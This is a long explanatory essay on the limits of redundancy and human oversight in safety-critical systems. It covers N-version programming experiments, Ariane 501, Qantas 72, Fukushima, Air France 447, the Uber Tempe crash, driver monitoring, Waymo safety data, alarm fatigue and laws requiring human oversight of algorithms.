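Identical copies give no protection against a design mistake, since every copy contains it. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed having separate teams write different programs for the same task, running them side by side, and using the majority answer. By the 1980s, engineers were using pairs of such programs. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the control system for the slats and flaps, which the aircraft could land without.

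The case for this approach depended on different programs failing independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to examine simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

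The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher was probably not the cause. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others and lead different people into the same errors.

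### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading advocate of multi-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics blamed the shared failures on careless development, saying that the students had followed no common standard and that the acceptance test was too short. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of cases on average, whereas those in one of the UCLA experiments had failed on 27%. They conceded that this comparison might be unfair, since the UCLA test cases may have been unusually hard. But they knew of no data showing that any kind of testing removed shared faults in particular.

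Another objection was that the task was small and left little room for variety. Knight and Leveson answered that their short specification described what the program should do but not how, so programmers had more freedom than in the UCLA work, where long specifications prescribed the algorithms. The critics reported finding few identical faults in their own programs, but different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the critics had tested for that.

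The critics also disputed the definition of failure. If three programs give three different wrong answers, there is no majority, so the system produces no output instead of a wrong one. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure. The better definition depends on the application, because a railway signal can turn red when the programs disagree, but an airliner's controls have to keep working.

The best support for Knight and Leveson came from NASA. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, led by David Eckhardt, used 20 programs from four universities and again found that failures were not independent. According to Knight and Leveson, the teams developed the programs much as the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part.

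Neither study shows that voting is useless. In the original experiment, groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of cases, making them nearly 20 times as reliable as the average single program. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been closer to 0.0001%. Knight and Leveson objected mainly to relying on the larger improvement that independence would give. Students wrote all the programs in both studies, and it is uncertain how much professionals would differ. However, one participant with over ten years' experience also made mistakes that coincided with a novice's.

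Multi-version programming stayed rare because writing three programs costs about three times as much as writing one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because large language models have made code much cheaper to write. Programs written by the same model may well share the same mistakes, so the lower cost does not remove the problem Knight and Leveson found.

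### Ariane 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. The rocket had two units to measure its movements, one active and one running alongside as a backup. They had identical hardware and ran the same software, which engineers had carried over with little change from the Ariane 4.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to a single conversion between number formats. The software tried to convert a value based on the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 had, so the value became too large. The backup unit treated this as a fault and shut down, as its specification required. The active unit did the same within a fraction of a second. The main computer then processed the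 active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The calculation that failed was useful only before liftoff. Engineers had let it run for the first 40 seconds of flight so that Ariane 4 could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, which it had done once, in 1989. They had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they thought the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

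Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if a part has broken at random, because the other unit is probably healthy. The inquiry board concluded that Ariane's engineers had concentrated on random failures. Their rule shut down two units whose hardware was working properly, and it would have shut down any additional identical units too. The board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates. It also found that a ground test using Ariane 5's expected flight path would have revealed the error, but nobody had run one.

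### Qantas Flight 72 and the outvoted sensor

On Qantas Flight 72, two of the three air data units worked normally throughout, but the aircraft still dived twice. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains why bad readings from the third unit were not caught when the units were compared.

The flight computers normally averaged the angle of attack from units 1 and 2, after checking that all three units agreed. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single false reading, or spike, well. But unit 1 was mislabeling some of its data and sent repeated spikes. When two came 1.2 seconds apart, the computers could accept the false value and push the nose down. The first command lasted less than two seconds, yet it threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the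 ceiling. Twelve people were seriously injured.

Always taking the middle of the three readings would have excluded the spikes, because the two healthy units agreed. Three units were therefore enough, and the weakness was in the rule for combining their readings. Peer reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment had missed this weakness when Airbus developed the system in the early 1990s. Airbus redesigned the rule after the accident.

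Even a sound voting rule can pick the wrong answer if two sensors fail in the same way. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. Workers had rinsed the aircraft with water a few days earlier without properly protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water inside two of the three sensors froze during the flight, and both stuck at nearly the same value. The computers therefore rejected the third sensor, which was working. The crew slowed down at low altitude to check the stall protection, not knowing that the stuck sensors had made it ineffective.

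### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had six reactors and 13 emergency diesel generators. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off its outside power. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the generators started up to power the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 meters high flooded the site. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of about 6 meters.

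The flood left only one of the 13 generators able to supply power. Most of them were in basements, along with the electrical panels that distributed their output. Two air-cooled generators in a separate building stayed dry but were useless because the panels they fed were under water. At reactors 1 and 2, the flood also disabled the backup batteries, so operators lost most of their instruments. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted over the next few days.

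The generator that survived was also air-cooled and stood on higher ground at reactor 6. Operators used it to cool reactors 5 and 6, neither of which melted down. It was no more reliable than the others in ordinary use, but it was in a different location and didn't need seawater for cooling.

A value of *b* based on maintenance records would not have predicted this disaster. Technicians record leaking seals and dead batteries every year, but a very large tsunami may come once in several centuries, so its risk needs a separate estimate. TEPCO had a calculation from 2008 that gave a possible wave height of more than 15 meters at the site. The company doubted the assumptions behind it and asked for further study instead of building defenses.

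### The argument that redundancy can make things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that disasters are inevitable in certain systems, even if rare. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody fully foresees, and events move too quickly for people to work out what is happening. Three Mile Island was his main example. Every added safety device brings more parts and more possible interactions, so on this view redundancy can cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, for example, designers added a safety feature late in the project. In 1966 a piece of metal from it broke loose inside the reactor, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

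The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cold War, the United States kept a bomber circling near its missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968, the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four nuclear weapons aboard. Sagan pointed out that a crash on the station might have cut off reports from both the radar and the bomber, just as a Soviet attack would have, and so could have caused the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

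Adding redundant parts can eventually make a machine less safe. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and each engine stops without damaging the aircraft on one flight in 1,000, but bursts and destroys it on one flight in 10 million. With one engine, about 1,000 flights in a million end in disaster. Two engines reduce this to 1.2, and three to 0.3. With four engines the figure rises to 0.4, because a complete loss of power was already very unlikely with three, and the fourth is one more engine that can burst.

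Redundancy can also hide faults, because people have no urgent reason to notice a broken part when the system works without it. On a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777, one of several accelerometers in a navigation unit failed in 2001, and the unit kept working without it. In August 2005 another accelerometer failed. A software error then let the unit use false readings from the one that had failed in 2001, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet without a command from the crew. Nobody was hurt. Interlocked factory doors that share a relay can conceal a broken switch in a similar way.

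People may also take less care when each expects someone else to catch a mistake. Suppose an inspector working alone finds 90% of faults. Two independent inspectors who work just as hard would miss only 1%. But if each relaxes and finds only 70%, together they miss 9%, almost as many as the one inspector working alone. A mechanical backup can make managers less careful too. On earlier space shuttle flights, hot gas had repeatedly damaged the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, and managers accepted the damage partly because each joint had a second seal. *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after both seals in one joint failed on a very cold morning.

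These cases show that the mechanisms are real, but not how often they outweigh the benefits. Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s found that some complex, fast-moving organizations had very few serious accidents, which the researchers credited partly to redundancy. Perrow's theory is hard to test against such findings because it does not predict how often normal accidents should happen. It is more useful as a warning to look for new interactions whenever engineers add a safeguard.

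### Why independence is hard to prove

American regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's critical systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate this by testing a complete system. Engineers instead test single channels and calculate how often they would fail together.

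Suppose each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion, well within the limit of one in a billion. But if one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, both fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times the limit. Testers would need roughly 100 million hours to see one such failure. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such high reliability. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

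The sociologist John Downer extended the criticism to regulation in *When Failure Is an Option* (2009). He argued that redundancy lets manufacturers and regulators estimate a level of reliability that nobody could observe directly, but that the estimate depends on uncertain judgments about whether failures are independent. Downer accepts that modern airliners are extremely safe. In his later book *Rational Accidents*, he attributes much of their safety to manufacturers changing designs slowly and learning from past crashes and millions of hours of service. A new reactor or spacecraft has no comparable history, so the same kind of calculation deserves less confidence.

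### Where redundancy has worked

Twin-engine airliners have one of the best records. American regulators look for an average of no more than one engine shutdown per 100,000 engine hours before approving them for routes more than three hours from an airport. At that rate, one of the two engines would stop on about one ten-hour flight in 5,000. The chance that the other would stop independently during a three-hour diversion is about 3 in 100,000. Both engines would stop on roughly one flight in 170 million.

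Airlines have flown twin-engine airliners on long ocean routes since 1985, and no such flight is known to have crashed because both engines failed for unrelated reasons. In the well-known cases where airliners lost power from both engines, the failures had a shared cause. An Air Transat flight over the Atlantic ran out of fuel in 2001 because of a leak and glided to the Azores. Ice in the fuel starved both engines of a British Airways flight just before it reached Heathrow in 2008. A flock of geese disabled both engines of the US Airways flight that landed on the Hudson River in 2009. Everyone on these three flights survived. This pattern fits the formula, in which shared causes account for most double failures once separate failures are rare.

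Airlines have also removed some shared causes of failure. In 1983, mechanics left small rubber seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and the engines lost their oil over the sea near Miami. The crew restarted one and landed safely. Under American rules for long overwater flights, airlines must now avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. If they can't avoid it, they must take extra steps, such as having another qualified person check the work.

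Flight controls have a good record too. The ATSB knew of only one case in which the flaw behind Qantas Flight 72 had made an aircraft dive, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The air data units had produced that kind of false data three times in more than 128 million hours of operation. These aircraft have two kinds of flight control computer with different hardware and software, so a single programming error is less likely to disable all of them. Dangerous combinations of failures have been rare, though this record doesn't prove that the failures are independent.

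The space shuttle used four computers with identical software and a fifth with different software, in case an error stopped the other four. Shortly before the shuttle's first launch in April 1981, the fifth computer could not synchronize with the others, and NASA postponed the flight by two days. Over the next 30 years the shuttle flew 135 missions, and no crew had to hand control to the fifth computer. NASA lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, but the computers did not cause either loss.

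## People as monitors and backups for automation

The usual backup for an automatic machine is a person, who, unlike the space shuttle's fifth computer, cannot wait 30 years for a failure without getting worse at the job. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) sorts these arrangements by the person's place in the machine's decisions. A person in the loop approves each action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop watches the machine act and steps in when necessary. A person out of the loop may give some initial guidance, but the machine then acts independently. Airline pilots using an autopilot and drivers of partly automated cars are on the loop, and much of the evidence against relying on people comes from tasks like theirs.

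### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make operators' skill more important while removing the conditions that maintain it. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as many tasks as they can and leave operators the rest. Operators also have to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner. He will also find it harder to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy correction. Yet he needs more skill than usual, because he takes over only when something is wrong.

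An operator who takes over from automation needs to understand the plant. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In manual plants, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which is impossible for someone who has to take over in seconds.

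Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, so an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they mean. And if managers installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than an operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

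Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 did until it reached its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She thought a plant should shut itself down if that was simple and cheap. She thought nobody should build a plant whose failures would be too fast for people to handle, have unacceptable consequences and be beyond any reliable automatic response. Otherwise, she recommended that operators keep in practice by running the plant by hand for part of each shift or using a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of. Her argument implies that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

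### Experiments on monitoring

During the Second World War, British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay for submarines missed more and more radar signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, equal steps, and reported its rare double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written for research on tank crews, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. Many later experiments found a similar decline, at least half of which occurred in the first 15 minutes.

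A 10% drop is too small to support Bainbridge's claim that effective watching is impossible. But Mackworth's pointer took a double step about 24 times an hour, whereas a good autopilot may not fail for years. People detect a smaller share of signals when the signals are rarer, so people monitoring real systems probably miss a larger share than people did in the laboratory. However, real control rooms have more to look at than a blank dial. In some experiments with 6 to 36 displays, performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

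Some of the decline in detection may be reasonable. An observer can miss a signal because she cannot tell it from the background, or because she wants more evidence before she reports one. In many experiments, observers could still distinguish signals as well as before but became more reluctant to report them, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. If so, breaks and coffee would help less than one might expect, because a rested observer would still have good reason to expect no signal.

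Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor an automatic system while doing other work. Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for engine malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures, detecting about a third of them compared with about four fifths in the other group.

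When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whatever the system's reliability. This suggests that participants missed failures when they had other tasks because they were busy, not simply because they had grown tired. They gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, which is sensible until the machine fails. The sessions were short and the malfunctions frequent, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people behave after months with a machine that almost never fails.

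In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported two forms of automation bias in another simulated flight. Students monitored gauges with or without a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to give a prompt, students who had it responded correctly to about 59% of events, compared with about 97% of the same events for students without it. Students with the computer also often followed its wrong advice, even though the gauges contradicted it.

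### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight computers rejected the conflicting data as designed, disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust, and switched to a mode with fewer limits on what the pilots could do.

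The French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) describes the next few minutes. The copilot at the controls rolled the aircraft too much and pulled its nose up sharply. Within a minute, it climbed, slowed and left the range in which it could fly normally. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognize the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

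The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and no display was wrong for more than about a minute. The crew mainly had to keep the aircraft level until the readings recovered. A procedure for this specified what pitch and thrust to set, but neither copilot had practiced it, or any manual flying, at high altitude. This closely fits Bainbridge's argument, because the autopilot normally did all the high-altitude flying and the crew had to take over in turbulence, at night, with the instruments disagreeing.

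Besides poor skills, the crew had to deal with missing and confusing information. They got no message that the computers had detected a disagreement between the airspeeds. Guidance bars on the displays disappeared and reappeared, and may have led the pilots to think they were doing the right thing. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could bring the warning back.

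Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. But BEA found that crews on those flights had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, and that the industry had not identified and corrected this. BEA criticized the industry's safety model for assuming that a crew would first control the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. A surprised crew may fail to control the aircraft and never get to the later steps. BEA recommended regular training in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude.

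### The Uber test car in Tempe

Drivers usually have much less time than pilots to take over from automation. In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner says that a pilot at cruising altitude usually has several minutes, while a driver may have one second.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a backup driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* notes that the backup driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a phone.

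The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a pedestrian and something else, and could not predict her path. It could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that each new classification also reset the record of her movement. The software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled its own emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking did not work while the computer was driving. The car therefore began to slow gently, and alerted the operator a second later.

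The car was traveling at 40 miles per hour. It was about 100 meters from Herzberg when it detected her, 21 meters away when it recognized the emergency, and less than 4 meters away when it alerted the operator. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 50 meters to stop. An operator watching the road could therefore probably have avoided the collision, but the alert came too late for anyone to prevent it.

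The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the deadly Uber self-driving car crash. It also criticized Uber's weak safety procedures and failure to deal with operators' complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and Fortune reports that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division. Uber's cars in the area had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, though most were minor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

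The operator's distraction went far beyond the lapses in Mackworth's experiment because she chose to look at a phone. But a company that asks one person to watch a car drive itself, evening after evening, should expect some operators to do this.

### Attentive drivers who still crash

Even drivers who watch the road may fail to prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a 2018 paper by Victor and colleagues, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which drivers spent about 30 minutes on a test track in a partly automated car that steered and kept its distance reliably. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Almost 30% of people let the car drive straight into the object, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

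Of the 76 drivers in the relevant comparison, 21 (28%) hit an object while looking at it. The researchers had told them about the driving system's limits and their responsibility to supervise it, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed seem to have expected the car to avoid the object, or to have realized too late that it would not.

The test track probably made this worse, because people assume that researchers will not let them get hurt. Some drivers may also have thought a garbage bag was harmless. However, owners of such cars experience much more than half an hour of good performance, so they could have even stronger expectations. The result is also a problem for safeguards that measure attention by where people look.

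### How cars check on their drivers

Many cars check whether a driver is holding the wheel by measuring the twisting force of his hands. A driver who holds the wheel lightly may get a warning, while a weight hung on one side can satisfy the sensor. Some cars have wheels that detect touch instead. Others use an infrared camera, which works in the dark, to estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and whether his eyelids are closing. If he looks away for too long, the car shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may then slow down or prevent him from using the automation again. Like the vigilance devices on trains, these systems can confirm that a person has responded, but not that he understands the situation.

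European rules have required a distraction warning on new models since July 2024 and on all new cars since July 2026. Above 50 kilometers per hour, the car must warn a driver who has looked away from the road for about 3.5 seconds. At 110 kilometers per hour, it travels 107 meters in that time. A shorter limit would catch more distraction but would also trigger the warning when a driver checked a mirror or a junction.

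American regulators have relied more on investigations and recalls. Kahn and colleagues report that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails or calls. Within weeks, a driver using the system died when his car hit a truck's trailer. He had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

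In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to change their software. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who were repeatedly inattentive. Four months later, after at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened another investigation to see whether the update had worked. Those crashes do not show that it failed, because nobody outside Tesla could say how many there would have been without it. Kahn and colleagues point out that drivers could easily ignore the instructions and turn off some of the new features.

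Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's eyes, but in early 2024 two Fords using the system hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. NHTSA opened an investigation that spring and expanded it in January 2025.

In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated driving systems as acceptable for one, marginal for two and poor for eleven. A few months later, the institute and its sister organization reported that crash records and insurance claims for Nissans and BMWs gave no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what features such as automatic emergency braking already did. Claims data show whether a car has a system but usually not whether it was on, so they could miss a modest benefit or harm. They also cannot show how much stricter driver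 monitoring would improve or worsen the record.

Drivers have little reason to want stricter monitoring. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins told Scientific American that people will buy partly automated cars to do more of the things that already distract them, and that nobody will buy one just to monitor it.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis do not depend on an onboard driver's attention, but they still sometimes need help from people. When a Waymo car meets a situation it cannot interpret, such as a road partly blocked by construction cones, it can send images and a question to a remote worker. The worker might suggest a path, but the car continues to control its own steering and brakes. People are much better suited to this job than to watching for emergencies, because the car alerts them when it needs help and can usually wait for the answer.

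Remote help does not work in emergencies that last only a few seconds. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. No remote worker intervened in time. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in 2024.

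Many cars may also need help at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some waited too long for answers and blocked traffic. This was a common-cause failure, because one event overloaded the backup for the whole fleet.

The best evidence on crashes so far favors Waymo's cars over human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The 85% estimate is based on very few crashes, so its confidence interval included reductions as small as about 40%.

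Insurance claims show a similar result, and they are a useful check because they do not depend on what police record. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) found that Waymo had two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, when human drivers would have been expected to have about 26. Even if Waymo was lucky and its long-run average for that distance is seven claims, that is still about 73% fewer than human drivers.

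Waymo employees conducted the crash study, and Waymo worked with the insurer Swiss Re on the claims study. Both companies have an interest in the result, although the crash data are largely public and outsiders can check many of the calculations. Comparing Waymo's taxis with human drivers is also difficult. Many minor crashes go unreported, and the averages for human drivers include old cars, drunk drivers and roads the taxis did not use. The taxis also drove mainly in places with mild weather.

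Neither study covers enough driving to settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The recent US rate is about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. An average can also hide specific faults. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia.

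### Why alarms lose their force

Many monitors depend on alarms, which Bainbridge considered necessary. But they run into the base-rate problem that Parasuraman and Riley described, in which rare dangers make most alarms false. In general, if a fraction *p* of cases are dangerous, and the alarm sounds in a fraction *s* of those and a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the chance that an alarm is real is

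*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose a hospital's computer checks 10,000 prescriptions, of which 20 are dangerous. It flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 4% of the rest, so it classifies 96% of all prescriptions correctly. This produces 19 real alerts and 399 false ones, so only about one alert in 22 is real. If doctors learn to dismiss nine alerts out of ten without much thought, they will act on about two of the 19 real ones.

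A less sensitive system could prevent more harm. Suppose the hospital keeps only the most serious warnings, and the computer then flags 14 of the dangerous prescriptions and 40 harmless ones. About a quarter of the alerts are now correct. If doctors then dismiss only half of them, they will act on seven dangerous prescriptions instead of two. The result depends on how many alerts doctors still dismiss, so a hospital would have to measure that.

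Doctors dismiss most drug alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts in American outpatient care and found that clinicians had overridden 52.6%. They judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. Many alerts therefore deserve to be overridden, and a high override rate does not prove carelessness. The other half of the sample is more worrying, because it suggests that useless alerts had made doctors quicker to dismiss useful ones.

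### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people who supervise automation can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, Elish wrote, the human "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions" (quoted in The Straits Times). The operator is the last person who could have prevented the accident, so her mistake is easier to see than the decisions about training, displays and staffing that many people made years earlier.

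The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame because she was watching videos when she should have been monitoring the car. But Uber had disabled the emergency braking and removed the second operator, and none of its managers faced charges.

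People can also be blamed for the errors of a machine they don't supervise. Kahn and colleagues describe how the British Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Investigators preferred to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the system was wrong.

Courts sometimes hold companies responsible along with, or instead of, the human operator. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, two-thirds responsible. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the crash of Flight 447, reversing their 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible".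 The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions.

Airbus had known of problems with that type of speed sensor since at least 2002, according to an AP investigation cited in the agency's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). BEA's report says Air France had begun replacing the sensors two days before the crash. The verdict is a weak incentive for anyone designing a cockpit today, because it came 17 years after the accident, the fine was only 225,000 euros for each company, and both companies said they would appeal.

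### Whether the law should require human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that help judges or welfare agencies make decisions. He found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected of them. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice, and they sometimes override good advice in ways that make decisions less accurate or less fair.

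Green's greater concern was that oversight rules can make a flawed system seem legitimate. An agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and the official can blame the algorithm for a bad decision. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the evidence before the agency went ahead.

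A supervisor who catches a third of a machine's errors reduces the harm by a third, as long as she adds no errors of her own. But if an agency accepts a machine that errs one and a half times as often because she is there to check it, the benefit disappears.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that accident reports give a biased sample, because a pilot who notices a wrong setting and corrects it rarely appears in any statistics. People can also use information that a machine lacks, as missile-warning officers have done when they doubted reports of an attack. Bainbridge herself wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. At Three Mile Island, some people made the accident worse, but someone else eventually worked out that the relief valve was open.

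Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error, but think a well-designed combination of human and technical safeguards offers the best chance of limiting the risks. The evidence for this is stronger for some jobs than for others. A doctor who has ten minutes to review a diagnosis can help, as can a remote worker giving guidance to a stopped driverless car, but an operator who must notice a silent failure within two seconds will often be too late. Sometimes it is better to reverse the roles. With Auto-GCAS, the pilot stays busy flying while the computer does the tedious job of monitoring for a possible collision with the ground.

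Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many of those that companies and governments use in hiring, education, credit and policing. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or similar control. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

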